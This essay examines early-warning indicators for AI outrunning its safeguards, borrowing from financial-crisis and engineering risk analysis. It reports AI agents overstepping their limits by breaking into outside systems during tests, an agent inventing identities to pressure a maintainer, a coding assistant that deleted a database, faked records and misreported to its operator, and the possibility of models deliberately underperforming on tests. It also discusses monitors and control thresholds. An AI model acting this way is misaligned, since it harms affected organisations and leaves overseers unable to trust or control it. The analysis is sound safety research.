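# Early-warning signals that AI development or deployment is outrunning its safeguards

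## What an early warning is and how its reliability is judged

An early-warning signal is an observation that makes a later failure seem more likely and comes while there is still time to act. Central banks watch credit growth for signs of a coming banking crisis, and airlines check maintenance records for faulty parts that could cause an accident. In artificial intelligence (AI), the worry is that companies train more capable models, or deploy them more widely, faster than they can make them safe. What would be the first sign of this, and would it come early enough to act on?

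There is no agreed definition of an early warning or agreed way to judge its reliability. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, governments lack a common framework for analysing cases in which people lose control of an AI system, and there is no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to such a loss of control.

### The safe limit

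A safe limit is the level of ability or use beyond which existing safeguards no longer keep the risk acceptable. It depends on the safeguards as much as on the model, so the same model may be within the limit in a sealed test environment and beyond it with live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company checks at each stage from training to release whether its combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

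A threshold is a value of an indicator, fixed in advance, that should trigger a stated response. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from a model's abilities alone, defining "critical capability levels" at which a model without added protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model that reaches one may still be within the safe limit, but whether it is acceptable now depends on those protections. Because full assessments happen only at intervals, Google also sets lower alert thresholds to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. The gap between the alert and the critical level is a safety buffer, which fast progress can use up between two assessments.

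Going past the limit matters more in AI than in many other technologies because failures can compound. This happens most simply when companies run copies of one model in many places at once, since every copy has the same flaws. If a model mishandles one task in 100,000 and customers give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day. Those failures are correlated, because whatever makes one copy fail will tend to make the others fail too.

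Agents add a second route. These are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. One agent takes another's output as given and builds on it. If each of twenty steps is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 82% of the time. People also have less chance to step in, according to Inside Privacy, which draws on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

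Training can also entrench a flaw. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so a model that finds a shortcut its graders overlook will take it more often as training goes on. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one check on this, in which the company counts flags for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what it intended) across the steps of a training run. The company uses these counts in deciding whether to continue or change the run. For all these routes, intervening is easiest early, when there is still little evidence.

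### Where signals come from

Internal signals are alerts, tests and logs inside AI companies. In September 2026, for example, a model reached the live internet during training and OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Institutional signals are incident reports, regulators' findings and the conduct of companies and their staff. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Such an allegation is a weaker signal than a regulator's finding, but it can come sooner.

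Market signals are bond yields, share and credit prices, and insurance terms. A higher yield on an AI developer's bonds would be such a signal if lenders demanded it because they were worried about safety and not just about profits.

Any of these can come too late. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. Choosing an earlier or later measure can change a risk estimate severalfold. Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, describes a study of the US space shuttle's heat-shield tiles that she delivered to NASA in 1990. Maintenance crews had found a few tiles poorly bonded to the hull. She used weak bonds as the precursor and put the risk of an accident caused by the tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. A contractor later redid the analysis using tiles lost in flight as the precursor. Only one had come off in the first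 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more came off, it went back to about 1 in 1,000. Lost tiles were too rare to support an estimate, and crews could find weak bonds well before any tile fell.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Paté-Cornell describes an airline whose maintenance errors sometimes let the flaps and slats on one wing drop during flight. No accident had followed, apparently because the drop had never come at a critical moment. Her group calculated how likely a drop was at take-off, at landing or in bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure. Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents, but only if someone records them.

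### Hits, false alarms and the noise-to-signal ratio

Most of the working vocabulary for judging such signals comes from research on financial crises. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed a system that watches several economic indicators and treats any that passes its threshold as a warning of a currency crisis within 24 months. Each month then falls into one of four cells:

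| | Crisis follows within the window | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A: good signal | B: false alarm |
| No signal | C: missed signal | D: correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of real failures that the signal preceded, here A/(A+C). The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without a failure in which the signal fired anyway, B/(B+D). The base rate is how common the failure is before anyone considers a signal, or (A+C) divided by all the months. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, sets out the measure that Kaminsky and her co-authors used to choose their thresholds:

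noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate ÷ hit rate = [B/(B+D)] ÷ [A/(A+C)]

A perfect indicator scores zero. An indicator that scores one fires as readily in calm periods as before crises, and is useless.

The hit rate in this formula counts months, so an indicator that stays on for two years before a crisis scores better than one that comes on once. Counting crises instead can greatly change how indicators rank. In Edison's sample of 28 countries, the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for price levels) ranked first by the ratio but fifteenth by the share of crises it had signalled at least once. It had stayed on for long stretches before some crises and had not come on at all before many others. Anyone quoting a hit rate for an AI monitor needs to say whether it is the share of incidents caught or the share of bad actions caught within them.

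An indicator's warning threshold sets the balance between crises caught and false alarms. *Evaluating EWIs* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, illustrates this with a British early warning indicator (EWI), the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares lending relative to national income with its long-run trend. A threshold of 9 gave warning of both the 1991 and 2007 crises, along with some false alarms. Thresholds above 11.5 missed the 2007 crisis, and those below 9 added false alarms without catching any more crises. Two crises are very little evidence for setting a threshold, so researchers pool data across countries. *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) used 29 banking crises and 87 currency crises, and nobody has a comparable sample of serious AI failures.

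### What an alarm is worth

A good hit rate does not make an alarm believable when the failure is rare. Take an invented AI failure with a 1% chance of happening in any month, and a signal with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.125, better than that of any indicator Reinhart and her co-authors tested. Over 1,000 months, 10 bring a failure, and the signal fires before 8 of them. It also fires in 99 of the 990 months without one. So there are 107 alarms, of which 8 are real:

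chance of failure after an alarm = (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.008 ÷ 0.107 ≈ 7.5%

The alarm raises the estimated risk more than sevenfold, to 7.5%, but it is still wrong more than nine times in ten. A perfect hit rate would raise the 7.5% only to about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 45%. When failures are rare, effort spent reducing false alarms usually increases an alarm's credibility more than effort spent catching the last few failures. If a second signal with the same record also fired, the estimate would rise to about 39%, but only if the two signals' errors were independent. They probably aren't independent when both signals come from monitors that read the same written reasoning from a model.

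Data on financial crises show the same effect. In tests by Reinhart and colleagues, stock prices had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.46 for both banking and currency crises. Yet after a stock-price signal, the chance of a banking crisis was 23% and the chance of a currency crisis was 48%, because the base rates were about 12% and 29%. BIS's *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018) warns against confusing the share of crises preceded by a threshold breach with the chance of a crisis after a breach. Breaches may have preceded 66% of crises, but the chance of a crisis after a breach was around 50% in the BIS sample.

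Whether 7.5% is enough to act on depends on how much loss the action would cause and how much damage it would prevent. Suppose the invented failure would do 100 units of damage. A precaution that causes 1 unit of loss and halves the damage is worth taking, because it prevents 3.7 units of damage on average. A halt that causes 20 units of loss and prevents all the damage is not worthwhile, because it prevents only 7.5 units on average. If the failure would do 1,000 units of damage, the same halt would prevent 75 units on average and be worthwhile. People who agree about the reliability of an AI warning may disagree about how to respond only because they expect different amounts of harm.

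OpenAI took measures of both kinds in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that expanded monitoring increased the computing power needed for the model activity it covered by an estimated 20%, while the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI based the hold on both a breach, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

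Economists have objected to the noise-to-signal ratio on similar grounds, because it leaves out both the base rate and the costs. Alessi, Detken and Oprică, in *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises*, argue that such measures are a key reason why economists remain unconvinced by early-warning models. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a BIS working paper, proposes judging indicators by the decision a policymaker faces, including how early and how steady the warning has to be.

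The count of false alarms can be too high. If an alarm leads a company to fix a fault, no failure follows, and the alarm is recorded in cell B as false. Paté-Cornell observes that organisations know when they have failed but often do not know when they have succeeded. A correct signal can also be counted as false because it came early. The BIS does this when the crisis comes five or six years after the warning instead of within three.

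### Time to act

Even a reliable signal is useless if it comes too late. A warning helps only if

lead time > time to notice + time to escalate + time to decide + time to contain

where lead time runs from the first visible sign to the harm. Banking indicators have plenty to spare: Borio cites work in which they gave between one and four years' notice, at least on the data used to build them. For AI agents the sum can come down to minutes. In the September case at OpenAI, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it. The company's general rule, as Help Net Security describes it, is looser. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour may therefore pass before anything stops. That is ample against a harm that takes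 a day to unfold, and no use against an agent that needs twenty minutes to steal a set of passwords.

The rule does limit the time to decide, which is otherwise the hardest part of the sum to predict. Most of Paté-Cornell's questions about any warning system concern this period: who hears of the signal, who can stop it from being passed on, and how soon it reaches someone with the power to act. Lowering the threshold adds lead time at the start, but people switch off an alarm that is too sensitive.

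### Three ways a warning fails

Sometimes there is no signal because nobody has built the instrument or turned it on. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the Hugging Face breach began in security tests during which OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running. In such a case, the absence of an alarm is little evidence of safety. In the worked example, a month without an alarm lowers the chance of failure from 1% to about 0.2%, but only because the signal is on and catches most failures. With no signal running, the chance stays at 1%. One response is to stop treating the absence of an alarm as permission to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

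In other cases the signal is already in the data, but nobody sees it until someone reads the records together. NASA had a map of debris hits for each of the shuttle's first 33 flights. When Paté-Cornell and her student Paul Fischbeck overlaid the maps, they found a pattern of damage under the right wing and traced it to insulation coming loose from the external fuel tank.

A warning can also fail because people see it and do not act, or do not act enough. The insurer State Farm noticed in 1998 that Firestone tyres were failing on Ford Explorers, but Ford reacted only after some 500 injuries and 150 deaths. Ford's warranty covered the car and Firestone's covered the tyres, which split the evidence between the two companies. NASA's response to the 1990 tile study was mixed. It raised the technicians' pay and used the study's map of the riskiest tiles to plan inspections, but it developed no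 effective test for weak bonds and gave astronauts no way to repair the heat shield in orbit. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after debris had struck its left wing. The study had identified the hazard but not the exact point of failure, since the debris seems to have first hit a reinforced carbon panel, a part the study had largely left out. NASA had by then lost its copy of the study and asked Paté-Cornell for another the day after the accident.

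## Proposed indicators and the thresholds attached to them

Several groups have proposed indicators to watch for in AI, so that people can agree on what counts as a warning before one arrives. The proposals differ most in whether they specify what to do when an indicator reaches a set value or leave that decision to whoever is in charge.

### Indications and warning

US intelligence services developed the "indications and warning" method during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop build-ups. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, adapts the method to AI. It defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results.

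An indicator, in this method, is a behaviour that analysts name in advance because it could signal progress towards loss of control. An indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. That a model might disable its own shutdown script is an indicator, and a log of a model doing so is an indication. There are seven indicators:

- scheming: covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
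- manipulation: finding and exploiting vulnerable users, operators or weakly supervised settings
- deception: creating false beliefs in people by misstatement or omission
- self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, tools, data or human help beyond what the operator allowed
- goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but not elsewhere
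- drift: gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated cycles of deployment

In one example of goal misgeneralisation, researchers trained a program to play a simple video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the program ignored it and kept going right.

The list came out of four closed-door meetings with AI companies and researchers, along with interviews and two crisis simulations. Nobody could have derived it by comparing systems that escaped control with systems that did not, because there is no such record. All seven behaviours had also appeared somewhere, in experiments or in products, before the authors published. As yes-or-no signals, then, the seven are permanently on, with a noise-to-signal ratio of exactly one. Any useful warning has to come from where the behaviours appear, how often, and in what combination.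 The authors' scale of levels tries to capture this:

| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 Medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator; behaviour still sporadic |
| 3 High | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
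| 4 Severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; behaviour that undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5 Emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

### Which level the record of 2026 implies

In February the authors declined to name a current level. In August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put three sets of incidents at Level 2. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models had reached the live systems of three outside organisations during tests. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent had invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

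The institute's own findings fit higher levels at least as well. In the Hugging Face case it identified two indicators (unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation), and the scale lists two indicators in one system under Level 3. In the British case it identified three (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and the scale lists three indicators in a single case under Level 4.

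The word "production" is part of the problem. These agents were all being tested, which points to Level 1, but they reached systems that real organisations were using, which points to Level 2 or above. It is also unclear whether meeting one criterion is enough to reach a level. If it is, the world had reached Level 4 before the scale existed, because in 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records that masked the deletion, and wrongly told its operator that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves link this pattern of behaviour to three indicators. Few people would call the episode a severe loss of control, so the Level 4 criteria make sense only if several must be met together.

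The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) offers a simpler test for the step from Level 3 to Level 4, which is whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, the summer's incidents stay below Level 4, because the maintainer refused the code and Hugging Face contained the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published after the rating, makes the case look worse, since the agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but the company then stopped the runs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety group Apollo Research, also focuses on consequences, grading loss of control by its severity and persistence.

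Level 3 looks like the best reading because incidents at two companies showed the same behaviour, and more have emerged since. *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, reports that Meta's models also broke out of controlled testing. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that by November AI companies had disclosed a series of further breakouts, often weeks or months late. The think tank CNAS (2026) had warned in July that the public might be seeing only a small part of the problem. A level based on published incidents is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

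The scale is also biased in the other direction, because it counts incidents without dividing by use. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If companies ran ten times as many agents with the same failure rate, incidents would also increase tenfold, and the level could rise even though no agent had become less safe. That is reasonable for a measure of total danger, but it makes the level a poor guide to whether safeguards are keeping up.

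The choice between Level 2 and Level 3 currently makes little practical difference because the scale sets no specific response for either. The August rating included a request that policymakers and developers pay attention, ask questions and seek clarity.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, specifies a response to the danger of AI that could triple a company's pace of software progress compared with 2020–23. Software progress means improvement that does not come from more computing power. For example, if a company had been halving the computing needed to train a model of a given ability every 12 months, tripling the pace would mean halving it every four months. After a year, the company would need an eighth of the original computing instead of half.

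Such a jump would probably come when models were already very capable, and it would leave less time for tests and outside review. It would also be hard to see from outside, because rivals can roughly estimate how many chips a company has but cannot easily observe its algorithms improving.

One warning sign is that a company has made three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months, and AI is plausibly the cause. The long window guards against mistaking a lucky run for a trend. If AI is very likely the cause, a year's worth of progress in six months is enough. Companies would measure progress every two months and use randomised trials and staff surveys to judge how much of it is due to AI.

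The 18-month window gives a later warning than the six-month one. Suppose the pace climbs steadily from its old rate, doubling after six months and tripling after twelve. The 18-month window reaches its threshold, three years' worth of progress at the old rate, in month 15, more than two months after the pace has tripled. The six-month window reaches its threshold in month 9, three months before the pace triples. If the climb takes twice as long, the 18-month window also gives three months' notice, but a company that measures every two months could lose most of it. The shorter window looks better whenever a company can establish the cause.

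The other warning sign is meant to catch sudden jumps, when there may be almost no time between doubling and tripling. The company tests whether a model can carry out AI research tasks without help. With ten tasks, for example, it might argue that a model unable to do five of them could not speed up research dramatically. The test doesn't have to measure the speed-up, but a dangerous model must be very unlikely to fail it, which means accepting false alarms. Under Forethought's procedure for handling these, the company pauses, gives a few employees the model and runs a trial of its effect on their productivity. If it then decides to proceed, it reviews the decision every month for six months and sets a new test that would trigger another pause.

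Either sign warrants a pause unless protections are already in place. The most important protections are security that could stop a state from stealing the model, controls that prevent a misaligned model from corrupting the training of its successors, and an outside body that must approve high-stakes decisions. Another protection limits the speed of development, but exempts a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The word "demonstrably" is important because every company tends to think its rivals are less cautious.

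### Pairing a risk with a control

Forethought's protections are broad requirements, with no measure of when a company has met them. Two kinds of indicator, used together, would provide that measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) defines a key risk indicator as a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a key control indicator as a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works. Under an if-then rule, when the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If it cannot, the company pauses development or deployment until it can.

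Take an invented company that will accept at most one agent breakout every four years, or 0.25 a year. Its agents carry out a million runs a year and try to break out in one run in 10,000, so there are 100 attempts. The pair might look like this:

| | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Key risk indicator | Share of breakout exercises the model completes | 20% |
| Key control indicator | Share of planted breakout attempts the monitor stops in time | 99% |

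If the exercises match real conditions, then at the threshold

breakouts per year = attempts × ability × share not stopped = 100 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2

This is within the company's tolerance. If a later model completes 80% of the exercises, the same monitor would let through 0.8 breakouts a year, and the company would need one that stops about 99.7% of attempts. To be 95% confident that it has such a monitor, the company would need about 1,000 planted attempts without a miss, compared with about 300 for a monitor that stops at least 99%. The least certain figure is the rate of attempts, which could change with each new model.

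The companies' published frameworks contain nothing like this pair. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management group, graded the frameworks of twelve companies that had made safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and reviewers then checked the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

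Numerical thresholds were among the companies' weakest areas. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting them for risk indicators, typically because they referred to "meaningful uplift" without defining it. No company scored above 10% for setting them for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). None showed in advance that its paired risk and safeguard thresholds would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. The highest score for committing to halt if safeguards fall short was 50%.

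OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That fivefold speed-up is well past the point at which Forethought would have the company pause.

These percentages measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it wrote. A framework could also score well with thresholds set far too high. SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it graded, from the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. The scores are also partly out of date, because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

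### A weekly council

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, wants a standing group of people to assess the warning signs that these proposals track with lists and numbers. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she calls for an AI risks council of technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. The council would meet every week to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models (models anyone can download), and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation would be. A classified assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

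The council is meant to catch warnings that sit in separate files until someone reads them together. Easterly's examples include the intelligence reports of summer 2001 and the engineers who warned about the O-rings before the Challenger disaster. But she chose them knowing that disaster followed, and nobody has counted the equally alarming memos that came to nothing. A group that looks for the most dangerous plausible story will catch more real threats but also raise more false alarms. Even if only 10% of its weekly meetings raised a false alarm, the official receiving them would get about five a year and might soon stop reacting.

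The United States has taken steps toward parts of this. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that in October a White House task force agreed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. CNA reports that in November the task force discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents. Neither account describes a weekly assessment or a single official who must act on it.

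Independent measurement is weaker still. The US government's centre for testing AI models has no permanent leader, a budget of $10 million a year and no recent public research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). A council without its own testers would depend on the information companies chose to provide.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement

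The proposals divide the work as follows:

| Proposal | Who measures | Who decides | Response fixed in advance | Reliability tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indications and warning | The institute, from published reports | Nobody named | None specified | No |
| Forethought's warning signs | The AI company | The AI company | Pause unless protections are in place | No |
| Paired indicators | The AI company, with outside checks at best | Usually its leadership | Meet the control threshold or pause | No |
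| Weekly council | Companies and government | One White House official | None specified | No |

One objection to fixing a response in advance is that companies will game the threshold or move it. A company that writes its own test can choose criteria that a model will easily fail to meet, or make little effort to find out what the model can do. The model might also deliberately underperform. Moving the threshold is even easier. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and in August it published a final framework without them. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–24 pace as an example of dangerously fast AI research, but the next version referred only to "historical rates".

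Some frameworks let a company relax the safeguards that a threshold requires. Anthropic's framework at the time allowed this if a competitor had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. There is a reasonable case for such a clause, since a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But if every company has this clause, one company with weak safeguards can give all the others grounds to lower theirs.

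Defenders of thresholds reply that people relying on judgement give in to pressure even more easily. Someone deciding just before a release whether a model is too dangerous knows that stopping will have bad consequences, but can't be sure that going ahead will. Easterly observes that institutions repeatedly discount evidence when acting on it seems costly or alarmist. If a company's framework states that it "may" pause, the company can go ahead with the release without breaking any promise.

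The reply is stronger than the objection. Thresholds don't bind companies, but outsiders could see xAI's retreat only because its draft contained numbers. If the company had promised to use its judgement instead, nobody outside could have pointed to a line that Grok 4 had crossed. The remedy for movable thresholds is therefore to make changes easy to notice, with outside testers and a dated public explanation for every change. Stelling and colleagues found a partial model in Anthropic, which published its reasons at length when, in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

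## Theory: whether failures must be preceded by signs

All of these proposals assume that a serious AI failure would show some sign beforehand. There is a mathematical reason to expect a sign before certain kinds of sudden collapse, but it holds only under conditions that many AI failures would not meet.

### Critical slowing down

As some systems approach a tipping point, beyond which they shift abruptly to a different state, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down. It is attractive as a warning because an analyst can look for it in the system's fluctuations without knowing in detail how the system works.

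A one-line model shows the effect. Let x be the distance of some quantity from its normal level. A fraction a of that distance carries over from each step to the next, and a random shock with variance s² arrives at every step:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

If a is 0.5, about 6% of a disturbance remains after four steps. If a is 0.9, it takes 22 steps for the disturbance to fall below 10%, and new shocks pile up on old ones in the meantime. Once the variance V has settled, it is the same from one step to the next, so V = a²V + s², which gives

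V = s² ÷ (1 − a²)

As *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from about 1.33*s*² to 5.26*s*², although the shocks are no larger. The correlation between each value and the next also rises, since it equals *a* in this model. At the tipping point, *a* reaches 1 and the system stops recovering.

*Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* uses as its indicator *a*, the fraction of a disturbance that remains from one measurement to the next, and cautions that a high value can result from frequent measurement alone. A quantity that recovers halfway from a disturbance in a day has an *a* of 0.5 in daily data and 0.97 in hourly data. Only a rise in *a* while the measuring interval stays the same is therefore a warning.

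Some systems do show warning signs before they reach a tipping point. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews experiments in which researchers pushed yeast cultures, cyanobacteria and a whole lake towards a tipping point and saw the expected signs. In each case, however, the researchers already had good reason to think that the system had the kind of tipping point that produces such signs.

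### When there is no such sign

Critical slowing down is a usable warning only if the pressure on the system changes slowly compared with how fast the system recovers, the disturbances are small, and the recovery rate falls to zero at the tipping point. Someone must also measure the right quantity, often enough and for long enough.

A large shock, such as a meteorite strike, can make a healthy system fail without any slowing beforehand. So can an unlucky run of small shocks. Fast change is another exception. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) explains that a system may have a stable state at every moment and still fail because that state moves faster than the system can follow. If conditions jump past the threshold in a single step, there is no period when a is 0.9 to observe.

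Even when a system approaches a tipping point slowly, the usual warning signals can fail to appear. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows this in simple ecological models. In one, with young animals, adults and predators, the signals appeared only in the number of young, and only when the random shocks affected just the young. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in complex systems the signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point. Conversely, *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals and never tip.

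Early-warning signals can fail even when the theory applies, as a test on honeybees shows. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that standard models of a bee colony have a suitable tipping point. In simulations, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, and never reliably within a year. The researchers then examined temperature records from ten real hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. They scored each indicator by how well it separated the hives that collapsed from those that survived, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Variance scored 0.32 in daily data and 0.53 in readings taken every 20 minutes, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. Average temperature scored higher, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few to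 estimate these scores precisely, but the ranking is a reason to try the simplest measure first.

### Which AI failures could slow down first

The failures most likely to be preceded by signs are probably those in which a steady load wears down a system that keeps correcting itself. Suppose a company's reviewers can clear 100 alerts a day. If 80 arrive each day, a burst of 200 extra alerts takes 10 days to clear. If 95 arrive each day, the same burst takes 40 days. The reviewers keep up on ordinary days in both cases, so a count of overdue alerts on such a day would show nothing wrong, even though recovery from a burst takes four times as long.

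Recovery can be roughly measured in AI models themselves. EleutherAI, an AI research group, used Anthropic's published test results to estimate that known kinds of misbehaviour decline from one model to the next with a half-life of about four months. If that half-life grew while companies put in the same effort, it would suggest that correction was becoming less effective.

Engineers have also found the effect in machines. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) used it to detect when damaged drones were close to becoming unflyable. The theory suits drones well because their controllers constantly make small corrections. "Loss of control" here means that the drone can no longer be flown, not that a model is pursuing the wrong goal.

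A slow failure can also give warning through internal measures that deteriorate while standard test scores are still stable. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports this pattern in models that learn repeatedly from their own output. The paper extends its conclusion to reward hacking and to groups of interacting agents, but it reports experiments only on language generation and image classification.

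Many of the failures that worry AI companies most don't develop gradually enough to fit this theory. A new model replaces the old one in a single step, and an agent can suddenly gain internet access or find a software flaw that gives it access to a whole network. Warning signs are even less reliable if a model deliberately behaves well until it can misbehave successfully, because its response to small tests no longer reveals its condition.

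Collecting enough data is a problem even for the gradual failures. Telling a = 0.5 from a = 0.6 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 550 observations at each level. At one observation a day, that means a year and a half of data before the change and another year and a half after it, and companies replace their models much faster than that. Critical slowing down may therefore be useful for watching review teams and monitoring systems, but it does not guarantee that an AI failure will be preceded by warning signs.

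### Many small harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In an accumulative one, many smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

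Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, cheap connected devices have left homes and power grids open to attack, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. None of this ends civilisation, but then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official information, and governments cannot coordinate a response. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack.

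Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere. That makes a global collapse more plausible but does not show that it would be permanent, because regions that still function can also use those connections to help the ones that have failed.

The argument depends most on whether small harms accumulate. They may instead prevent larger ones, as when a minor cyberattack leads companies to fix flaws that a major one would have exploited. The illustration assumes that the harms reinforce one another faster than people adapt, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers have not yet built and validated models of these feedbacks.

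She also leaves open where the critical threshold lies and what would signal that society was approaching it. She answers the objection that such a process is too complex to track by arguing that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing what they find. This is a research programme that does not yet provide an indicator. One candidate, based on critical slowing down, is how long power grids, markets or public services take to recover from comparable disruptions. Longer recovery times would support the hypothesis and shorter ones would count against it, but neither trend would help much in predicting when a triggering shock might come.

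### A race between oversight and evasion

EleutherAI has put numbers on a narrower question, which is whether people can keep control of AI systems that increasingly build their own successors. Its model divides the AI work that goes into building new systems into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct later systems, and uncooperative work makes this harder. Each pool tends to reproduce itself, and some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems. Developers can fix only the misbehaviour they can see, and the visible share is

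O = m ÷ (m + e)

where m stands for the accumulated methods of detection and e for the accumulated ways in which misbehaviour escapes them. Uncooperative systems add to e deliberately, but e also grows simply because AI takes on work that is harder to check.

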